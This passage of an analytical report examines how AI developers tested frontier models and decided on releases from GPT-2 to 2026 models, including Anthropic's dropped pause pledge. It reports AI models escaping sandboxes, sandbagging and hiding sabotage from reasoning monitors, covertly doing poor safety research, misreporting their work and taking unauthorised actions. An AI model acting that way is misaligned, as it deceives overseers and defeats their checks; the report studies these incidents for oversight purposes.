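The threshold concerns whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them, on average, about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but Anthropic estimated that overall progress had less than doubled. Both estimates can be right, because research also has to wait for computing power and for experiments to finish. Whether the model has crossed the threshold therefore depends on how Anthropic converts productivity into progress, and a survey of staff can't establish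 the right conversion. METR suspects that the staff overestimated their productivity, which would make it more likely that progress has less than doubled.

For Mythos 5.1, the most important evidence was that staff had used it extensively and did not find it close to replacing them. They know the work, and they see failures that a benchmark would miss, such as a guess presented as fact. But they are also judging whether a machine can do their own jobs, and they work for a company that wants to launch it. It isn't obvious which way this would bias them. An outside group could check for bias by asking researchers elsewhere to judge the same work without knowing whether a person or a model had done it.

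Small panels of experts have similar problems. Anthropic asked three chemical weapons specialists to rate how much help Mythos 5.1 gave. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a score of 0, meaning no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search. In the June exercise on protecting rice from an engineered fungus, with Mythos 5, two teams of generalists beat all the plant disease specialists. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did marginally better than the generalists. Only five teams took part, and the graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, so the reversal may well be due to chance.

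The experts' views still have value. In its system card, Anthropic called its June decision on new biological weapons "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and an executive should probably take that admission more seriously than any single score. Still, running the old tests for another month would have helped little. Anthropic needed harder tests, and it had to start building them well before it had a model to try them on.

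### Ways to gain time

Developers can start testing before training ends. Apollo Research wants outsiders to carry out "training-run assessments", in which they examine copies of the model from different stages, the tasks and rewards used to train it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. It argues that tests of the finished model won't be enough to detect scheming. If a model learned during training to hide its bad behaviour, earlier records might still show it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that testers need to see more than a model's answers now that models can recognise tests.

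Apollo plans to offer these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But METR reached a similar view after examining GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, and no test of the finished model could rule that out. Even now the reassurance is limited, because OpenAI could catch clumsy misbehaviour and still miss more skilled attempts. The main obstacle to these assessments is that training records are among a company's most valuable secrets.

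A forecast made before training ends would give a company time to prepare safeguards. Extrapolating from earlier models is the easiest method, but it fails when a new model is much more capable than the trend predicts. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index of ability, and Mythos Preview scored well above the line through its predecessors. A forecast from that line would have underestimated the model, which Anthropic then decided was too dangerous for general release. Early results from the training run suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so forecasts based on partly trained copies look more promising. A developer could learn how large its errors usually are by recording its predicted scores for ten models and comparing them with the final scores.

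It could then use those errors to set a safety margin. Suppose the ability that matters doubles every four months, and a human trial takes four months to run and analyse. By the time the results arrive, the newest model is about twice as capable as the one in the trial. The company should therefore act when a tested model reaches half the dangerous level. (These figures are invented.)

METR left a margin of this kind when it evaluated GPT-5 by also considering the risk from models in the near future (*Progress Report*, 2025). When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed three months later, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, METR only had to confirm that it was a small step up from GPT-5. Such a margin saves a lot of work while progress is gradual, but it would have been little use for Mythos Preview, which was a large step.

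Safety margins also have drawbacks. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 broad blocks on cybersecurity requests because it was unsure how well its filters would hold up, and it accepts that the blocks stop some harmless work. It also applied extra biological safeguards to Mythos 5.1 without concluding that the model had crossed the higher threshold. Such precautions usually burden users less than a delay of several months would.

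Staged access provides far more trials than any test. If 1,000 selected users each run 30 tasks a day, they complete 30,000 tasks daily. If no failures are reported, one day is enough to bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000. This bound holds only if somebody would notice a failure. It also applies only to the kinds of tasks these users choose, so it covers accidents better than misuse.

A fixed period for outside review would prevent a developer from cutting testers' time when a launch is running late. Without one, reviews can arrive after the decision to release. On 12 March, five weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published its review of the company's report on the model's sabotage risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it criticised parts of the reasoning and identified minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. If METR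 had disagreed about the risk, the public would already have been using the model for over a month.

The right length for the review period depends on what reviewers are supposed to do. In 30 days they could rerun automated tests, read thousands of transcripts and organise an exercise with experts, but they couldn't complete a trial like the one with novices. It is faster to check a developer's methods without repeating its experiments. OpenAI chose this approach for tests of the worst that someone could do with a model, because few outsiders have the equipment to run them. According to OpenAI, the review exposed gaps that mattered to the decision. But reviewers who see only the developer's experiments are less likely to discover a danger that the developer never looked for.

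METR has tried separating reviews from launches. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies had no right to approve the public report, so METR had more independence than in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. However, they could redact their own information, and any of them could have left partway through without METR disclosing it. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not important to its conclusions, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. Regular reviews remove the pressure of a launch date, but reviewers still need the companies' goodwill as long as the reviews are voluntary.

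### The decision to use a model internally

By the time a company decides on a public launch, its staff may have been using the model for weeks. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available for internal use on 24 February 2026 and announced the restricted release six weeks later, on 7 April. Before internal use began, it held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems, which it had not done for any earlier model.

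A day is long enough to catch a model that misbehaves often, but too short to find rare behaviour or build a test for a new ability. Mythos Preview passed the review, and Anthropic later reported that early versions had occasionally taken actions they were clearly not allowed to take. Anthropic also discovered late in the process that it had been at risk of underestimating the model's abilities.

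In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved the safeguards and put it back into internal use. The public learned of the incident at least ten weeks after it happened, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Even a perfect review before the public launch would have come too late to prevent the incident or the breach of Hugging Face.

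METR's study of the four companies found that the problem extended beyond one model. METR judged that in February and March 2026, AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made these deployments hard to shut down, but it expected that they would be able to within months.

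Internal use is also how developers now learn what a model can do. Anthropic could ask its staff whether Mythos 5.1 could replace them only because they had worked with it. It also noted that it had somewhat weaker evidence on the model's alignment than for Mythos 5, because staff had used the newer model less. A company that waited for this evidence before allowing any internal use would never get it. It can instead start with a few people and tight restrictions, and give the model access to important systems only after reading the records of that first use.

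Different tests therefore have different deadlines. A company has to find out whether a model might escape or sabotage the company's work before giving it access to internal systems. It has until public release to study whether the model would help a novice make a weapon, provided that nobody steals the weights first.

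## What developers did with the estimates they had

Since 2019, developers have explained a few of their release decisions in enough detail for outsiders to compare what testers found with what the company did next. No company published a probability of serious harm in any of these cases. Executives may have had one, but the public record contains only test scores, labels and phrases such as "cannot rule out".

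### GPT-2, before there were thresholds

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a few lines of text with several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. The company had no safety framework yet and did not estimate how likely any of these harms was. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and published a version less than a tenth of that size, writing that it was not sure this was the right decision.

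Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Releasing in stages let OpenAI measure what each larger version would add. In a study by researchers at Cornell University, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, which was already public. Releasing the full model therefore seemed to add little to the risk of deceiving readers. OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse, but this was weaker support, since people who post fake reviews don't disclose which model wrote them.

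The delay probably protected people less than OpenAI had hoped. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. The delay also kept other researchers from examining the original for nine months, and some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The flood of machine-written text came years later, from much better models.

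### Two precautions in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In a small trial, participants' plans for acquiring a biological weapon had scored 63% on average with the model's help and 25% with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out, as it had for its previous models, that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for helping people with basic training make such weapons. Under the policy then in force, this uncertainty was enough to require the safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say.

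A summary by Anthropic lists filters that block dangerous answers in real time, more powerful filters that search for jailbreaks afterwards, and exemptions for some users. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to answer questions it should refuse. The filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. In 2026, Anthropic judged that the standard had proved feasible and noted that some other companies had adopted similar filters.

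It is still unclear whether Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need its safeguards. The laboratory trial of novices used models of the same generation and found no significant benefit from AI, although it could easily have missed a real one. The planning trial tested whether people could plan an attack on paper, which is a different task from carrying out the laboratory work, so both results may be correct. If so, the planning trial made the model look more useful to a beginner than it was.

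The evidence on whether the safeguards worked as the executives intended is stronger and less favorable. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 contractors had access to Anthropic's models during the eleven months when the filters were off for them, and that outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records of flagged conversations, so nobody could find a suspicious conversation without searching the raw transcripts.

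Anthropic later had another model read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, though how reassuring depends on how much the model missed. The two people who approved the launch in 2025 had still approved safeguards with a large gap.

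In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI described how it was strengthening its safeguards and expanding its tests. In July, two months after Anthropic took a similar precaution, OpenAI applied the High label for the first time, to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. It did so without definitive evidence that the model could give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. OpenAI still launched the product, but with extra filters, monitoring and account bans because of the label.

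More than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again treated a new model as High in biology only as a precaution, and added that laboratory trials might eventually change this conclusion. The label now depends partly on a scoring rule. On a test of practical laboratory know-how, Astra answered 63% of questions correctly, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. But it had refused many questions, and OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating a model, which raised the score to 90%. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of four tests, and would have exceeded two without this rule.

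The rule is sensible because an attacker may find a way around refusals. It also means that training a model to refuse more questions can never lower its capability score, so the precaution could last indefinitely unless somebody runs the laboratory trials.

### Weights that OpenAI could not take back

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss, after postponing the release twice. Because anyone could retrain the models once they were public, OpenAI trained a version before the release to be as capable as possible at biology and cyberattacks. It found that even this version stayed below the High threshold. It also compared the result with open models from other developers and found that gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download.

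OpenAI had two arguments for release, one about what the model could do and one about marginal risk. The first matters more, because if the retrained version had crossed the threshold, the existence of rival models would have been a poor reason to publish another dangerous model. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the findings before the release, and outside experts had checked the method.

Users soon published versions without the refusals, as OpenAI had expected. No large-scale harm is publicly known to have come from them, but one year is a short time to notice a rare harm, and attackers seldom disclose their tools. The test also measured what OpenAI could get the models to do in 2025. If someone finds a better way to retrain them in 2027, OpenAI can update its estimate, but it won't be able to undo the release.

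### The restriction that no policy required

Without human help, Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. According to a footnote in the system card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic's formal ratings would have allowed a general release. For example, Anthropic believed that the risk from new biological weapons would remain low even if everyone could use the model.

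The reason given in the card for the decision is that the same skill would help attackers if it were broadly available. The card gives no probability that attackers would misuse Mythos Preview and names no individual who made the decision. The evidence for the skill was strong, because an exploit either works or doesn't. It was uncertain how many attackers would use the skill and how quickly defenders could repair their systems.

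This is the clearest case of a company acting on a capability finding when no rule required it to. Without a rule, the company also had no published standard for when to lift the restriction. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with its cybersecurity and biology abilities blocked, and kept Mythos 5 for trusted partners. Nine weeks is much shorter than the 24-week head start in the simulation discussed earlier, but the blocks on Fable 5 presumably delayed most attackers for longer.

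Customers bore some of the burden of developers' precautions. Anthropic passes Fable 5 users' questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

Defenders seem to have used the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's programme with its partners found 10,000 critical software flaws in a month. But a few contractors got around the restriction by exploiting a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's systems, and they used Mythos Preview among other models. They had access to it for about two weeks, without working biological filters, until an outsider tipped off the company. Anthropic then shut them out within 90 minutes, and they did not get the weights.

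In September, Anthropic (2026) reported on the most notable misuse it had disrupted since December 2025. In the only case that involved a Fable or Mythos model, somebody copied the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The report may include so few such cases because the restrictions worked, because few people had access, or because the most capable attackers were the hardest to catch.

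### Astra: rated Critical and released

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. It released the model to the public four weeks later, on 3 September. OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough, so the release does not by itself show that OpenAI ignored the estimate. Whether OpenAI accepted the estimate is a separate question from whether it had grounds to think that the safeguards would hold.

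OpenAI's model Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI noticed that in one task, Astra had failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by using another it recalled from its training. The company therefore gave the score less weight and built a new test from 20 flaws that had become known more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor on the new test.

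The company's experts then had Astra attack a real browser and operating system, with up to 64 helper agents and no hints. It broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

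OpenAI applied the Critical label to Astra, although an executive who wanted to avoid it could have argued that the evidence fell short. One way to meet OpenAI's definition is to break into "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's experts had shown two successes. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could easily have asked for more evidence and launched under the lower label in the meantime.

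The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Both relied on an internal report. The public summary of that report omits details that might help attackers. It describes three disasters that the safeguards are meant to prevent, including an attack on the financial system that costs billions of dollars, but gives no probability for any of them.

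Some of the published evidence supports the decision. OpenAI gave models almost impossible hacking tasks and tested whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

One of OpenAI's safeguards for Astra is software that reads the model's written reasoning and stops suspicious work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in that reasoning. When testers told it to, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI responded that Astra was less likely to break rules unprompted. The case for launching therefore depended more on the model's good behaviour, while one way to check that behaviour had become less reliable.

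Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the system card to explain that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. That caveat would have been useful to readers at launch. In November, OpenAI reported that Astra had covertly done poor work on some safety research. The monitors mostly missed it, which weakens the evidence that the cyber safeguards work, though it doesn't show that they failed.

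Only part of the four weeks was a response to the capability estimate. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks because two of its models, neither of them Astra, broke into Hugging Face in July. The stricter controls in August were a response to what Astra could do. OpenAI held back some larger training runs until 28 August, and at launch it limited the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers. It also warned ordinary users that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

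### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back for its behaviour

On 28 September, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it would not release the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, although no capability estimate prevented the release. The new model was better at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of a Wall Street Journal report.

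The model had also become less honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools when this may have been unsafe. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain described a trade-off in which a model that gives up less easily when it meets an obstacle may also be more willing to get around one that somebody put there on purpose.

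OpenAI didn't tell reporters what standard the model had to meet or how it scored, so outsiders can't tell how far short it fell. OpenAI compared the model with GPT-6 Astra. A company can be much more confident in such a comparison than in an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, because testers give both models the same tasks and count how often each one lies about its work.

OpenAI released Astra, which could break into hardened systems, and then withheld another model for exceeding its instructions. A possible explanation is that OpenAI treats good behaviour as the main protection against a model causing harm on its own, so a model with Astra's abilities and worse behaviour would have undermined the case for releasing Astra itself. This inference suggests that companies consider findings about capability and behaviour together, and can accept less misbehaviour from a more capable model.

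A dangerous capability and a tendency to misreport work lead to different remedies. A company can filter a dangerous skill or restrict who may use it, and still sell the model's other capabilities. A model that misreports its own work is harder to sell, because customers would have to check everything it does. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were therefore commercial faults as well, and OpenAI's interests were roughly the same as the public's. With a dangerous capability, those interests often differ, since the skill that worries the testers may be the one that customers want.

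*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for a better model. The later launch shows that OpenAI became satisfied with a successor, but it doesn't show whether GPT-6.1 would have caused harm.

### A model that never left the company

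Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed that the company had a model, "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it had no plans to release. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of these. If so, Model 2 is not another case of a developer withholding a model because of its estimated danger.

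thezvi offers several plausible reasons for not releasing it. The model could be too specialised for other people's work, or too dangerous, or Anthropic may worry about helping others move faster. The evidence on its ability is mixed. It scored 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index, which thezvi equates with about a month of progress, but it did much better on a test of the work that Anthropic's researchers do. That fits the first explanation best.

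Anthropic clearly did decide to use the model internally. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff use it to write software, produce training data and automate other engineering work. The Next Web adds that the model had not been through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a release.

Incomplete testing may be acceptable for a model that only staff can reach, since novices can't ask it about weapons. Limiting access does less to reduce the risk of sabotage by the model itself, which needs no outside user. A company that uses an incompletely tested model to write training data for its next model could pass on a flaw before anyone finds it. No later evidence shows that this happened with Model 2.

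### When the launch came first

Companies sometimes release a model before its safety review is finished. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without prior review by the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described the episode to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had and said the board had approved them later. That later approval doesn't show whether the board would have objected if it had reviewed the tests beforehand.

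More often, a company releases a model when it has finished its review but not its report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. It described the earlier version as experimental, but users could ask that version the same questions. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025 and published one in August. In both cases, executives may have had a full set of results before the release, but nobody outside the company could check.

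Anthropic finished its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 in October 2025, five months after the model's release (Anthropic, 2025). It had already determined that Opus 4 did not cross the threshold that would require such a report, so finishing it after release did not break a commitment. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for later models.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated High for cyber ability, and its release in February 2026 led to a dispute over which safeguards that rating required. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that the company's own framework called for. OpenAI said the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that it was ambiguous (Fortune, 2026).

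The Midas Project also made an argument that doesn't depend on the wording. It argued that OpenAI could not prove GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the necessary autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model had already scored highest in the world on tests of autonomous work. Six months later, OpenAI acted on Astra because it couldn't rule out a capability. If it had applied the same standard in February, it would have added the safeguards. It may have become more cautious after the summer's incidents, or it may find it easier to be cautious about a threshold than about the conditions attached to one.

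### What the record leaves out

Companies choose which decisions to describe, and they have more reason to describe the ones that make them look careful. Suppose, hypothetically, that testers raise serious doubts about 20 of a company's models. The company holds back 4 of them and announces all 4. It releases the other 16, and outsiders learn of the doubts in only 4 of those cases. Outsiders then know of 8 cases and see that the company held the model back in half of them, although the true share is 20%. Public accounts can also make restraint look rarer than it is, because a company may drop a dangerous model without announcing it.

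Outsiders cannot count the models a company has dropped. Anthropic says it trains many versions it never plans to release, and some of them may have done badly in safety tests. Outsiders also rarely hear about disagreement within a company. Senior staff disagreed about the decision to raise Anthropic's misalignment rating in August, and the public knows this only because the company had Mythos 5 review the draft report with access to internal messages, and published the result. The review also criticised Anthropic for removing the whole description of an incident that it considered among the most informative about the model's alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

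The record can also be wrong because the company doesn't know what happened. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June without knowing about the April incident in its cyber tests. According to a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incident. External testers can also find such behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests, including attempts to create false identities online. Most came from Mythos 5, which trusted partners were already using.

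### What restraint can earn

A company may also gain from holding a model back. OpenAI's announcement that GPT-2 was too dangerous to publish brought the company far more attention than the model alone probably would have. Customers as well as regulators can infer from a Critical rating that a model is unusually capable. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap" on the day the company released it with this rating.

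Restricting access also makes it harder for rivals to copy a model by training on its answers. Keeping a model like Model 2 internal gives the company's researchers a tool that competitors can't buy. One analyst told Axios that if other companies slowed down while Anthropic did not, Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first.

Anthropic's stated reasons could still be true, since it could have wanted both to protect software users and to work closely with large customers. A restriction protects people whatever the motive, but the motive matters for predicting what the company will do when restraint isn't profitable.

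What a developer gave up because of an estimate is better evidence of how seriously it took the estimate than the wording of its announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic each had another strong product to sell when they held back a model. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it had been selling GPT-6 Astra for less than a month, had just added two smaller models, and promised more soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Anthropic could keep selling Claude Opus 4.6 while it restricted Mythos Preview. OpenAI did give something up, since it made the announcement the day before its annual developers' conference, where a new model would have been welcome. But no developer in the documented cases gave up its main source of income for long because of a capability estimate, so these cases don't show whether one would.

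### The decisions side by side

In the table, "capability" means the company acted mainly on what the model could do, and "behaviour" means the company acted mainly on what the model did without permission.

| Model | What was estimated, and how firmly | Who decided | Decision and main reason | Cost | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Possible misuse for fake text; no number, and OpenAI unsure | OpenAI, with no published procedure | Release in stages over nine months; capability | Little outside research on the full model | No strong evidence of misuse; students made a copy within six months |
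| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Help with biological weapons; plans scored 63% against 25%, threshold not ruled out | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Release with stronger safeguards; capability | Computing power, some harmless requests blocked | No clear benefit to novices in a laboratory; filters off for contractors for eleven months |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Help to novices with known biological weapons; no definitive evidence | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its safety group | Release as High, with safeguards; capability | Extra filters and monitoring | Question still open for GPT-6 Astra |
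| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Worst-case retrained version below High | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its safety group | Publish the weights; capability low enough | Two postponements; no recall possible | Versions without refusals appeared; no known large-scale harm |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Finds and exploits unknown flaws; strong evidence of the skill, no number for misuse | Anthropic, outside the requirements of its policy | Selected partners only; capability | Wider sales, and access for other users | Many flaws found; contractors gained access for about two weeks |
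| Model 2 (disclosed August 2026) | Somewhat above Mythos 5, with wide error margins and incomplete tests | Anthropic | Internal use only; apparently never meant for release | Unknown, perhaps none | None public |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Critical cyber ability, first not ruled out, then confirmed | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its safety group | Release after a delay, with safeguards; capability | Paused work, monitoring, interruptions for users | Covertly poor work on some safety research, mostly missed by monitors |
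| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | More deception and overstepping than GPT-6 Astra; scores not published | OpenAI | No release; behaviour | October launch and a more capable model | GPT-6.2 Astra released in November |

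## Why a company may avoid finding that a line has been crossed

When crossing a threshold carries a heavy penalty, the people who judge the evidence have a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High without firm evidence, but the rating only required it to add filters and monitoring, and it could still launch the product. It would probably have hesitated more if the rating had required a year's delay.

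Suppose a company would lose $1 billion, in lawsuits and lost customers, if a model had crossed a threshold and the company hadn't declared it. Declaring a crossing also costs money, whether or not the declaration is correct. If it only requires filters that cost $0.1 billion, the company gains by declaring once the chance of a crossing exceeds 10% (0.1 ÷ 1). If it requires a pause that costs $0.9 billion, the chance has to exceed 90%. If the pause costs more than $1 billion, no evidence will be strong enough. (These figures are invented.)

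A company can reasonably want stronger evidence before a more expensive response. But the expense should affect its decision, not its estimate of the model's capabilities, because the cost of a pause doesn't change what the model can do. If a finding that the model has crossed a threshold automatically triggers a pause, an assessor who thinks a pause would be a mistake can prevent it only by finding that the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

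A company can avoid finding that a line has been crossed without anyone lying, because testers make many judgement calls, such as which comparison group to use or whether an answer counts as helpful. Suppose an unbiased reading of the evidence gives a 60% chance of a crossing, or odds of 1.5. If testers resolve four such calls in the company's favour, and each choice is defensible but lowers the odds by a third, the odds fall to about 0.3, which is a 23% chance.

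### The pledge to pause

The best-documented case is Anthropic's. From September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy set the safeguards required at each level of model ability, and the company committed to pausing development and release if a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready. The 2025 version allowed temporary measures until those safeguards were ready, provided the measures reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

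The pledge had an exception from the start. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

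In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause development and release | Explain in a Risk Report why the benefits justify going ahead |
| Protection of the weights against theft by states | Required at higher levels of ability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Automated research | Two thresholds; crossing the lower one required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks | One threshold, at the higher level |
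| Future safeguards | Whatever would keep risk acceptable | Public goals that are "ambitious, yet achievable" |

Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It kept its existing safeguards.

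### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, has described how the old rules affected the people applying them. Under those rules, the next set of safeguards had to protect the model's weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the thresholds requiring these safeguards within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Staff could either try measures that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

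Everyone involved knew that declaring a line crossed could badly damage Anthropic, and Karnofsky thought it would do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

This is one person's account, and it supports a change he had promoted for about a year. He also works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But a company has little reason to publicise pressure on its own risk assessments, so his report of the pressure is credible. His view that the pressure changed nothing is weaker evidence, since people under such pressure may not notice when it affects their judgement.

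Karnofsky also describes a penalty that worked. Anthropic required its models to resist jailbreaks before release, which got many departments with different priorities to cooperate on filters that he thinks the company would not otherwise have built. The target was difficult but within reach. He compares this to running, where he finishes 5 kilometres faster when he chases his personal record than when he chases the world record. The case of Claude Opus 4 fits the earlier arithmetic, because Anthropic declared that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the line when it could respond with filters and still release it.

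### Was it a broken promise?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the models from state-backed hackers. In his view, this impression helped Anthropic by making work there more acceptable to people who feared the technology. He thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, because it was unworkable and the company should never have published it, but he still wants people to hold the company to account for the promise.

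The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collects these remarks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and largely agrees with them. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly instead of quietly editing the policy before a release. But he argues that anger at broken commitments held companies to them, and that if a company can cite that anger as a reason to stop making commitments, nothing is left to hold it to its word. He also fears that companies will use "you should see the other guy" to excuse going ahead at almost any level of risk.

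Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but says he never saw a voluntary pause by one company as a main purpose of such policies. He wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards and to give regulators something to copy. He also argues that a pause would be a poor alarm signal while testers can't show whether the risk is low or high. He expects that other developers would then treat the pause as an opportunity and the public would think Anthropic was raising a false alarm. He can imagine circumstances in which a pause would be right but doesn't trust anyone to define them in advance.

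He and his critics disagree more about what the word "commitment" allows than about the decision. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, concedes that he and many colleagues made the old policy sound far more binding than it was, which he calls poor judgement.

Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked the change but came to view it more positively. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. Using the exception would have created a new bias, because staff would have had to argue that Anthropic was adding little risk even when that was false. They prefer the open change, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. But they think it makes the release of an unacceptably dangerous model more likely, and they worry that other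 companies will weaken their own promises without adding Anthropic's new reports. They suggest easy commitments that Anthropic could still have made, such as requiring board approval to release models above a certain level of ability.

### More candid, or only less consequential?

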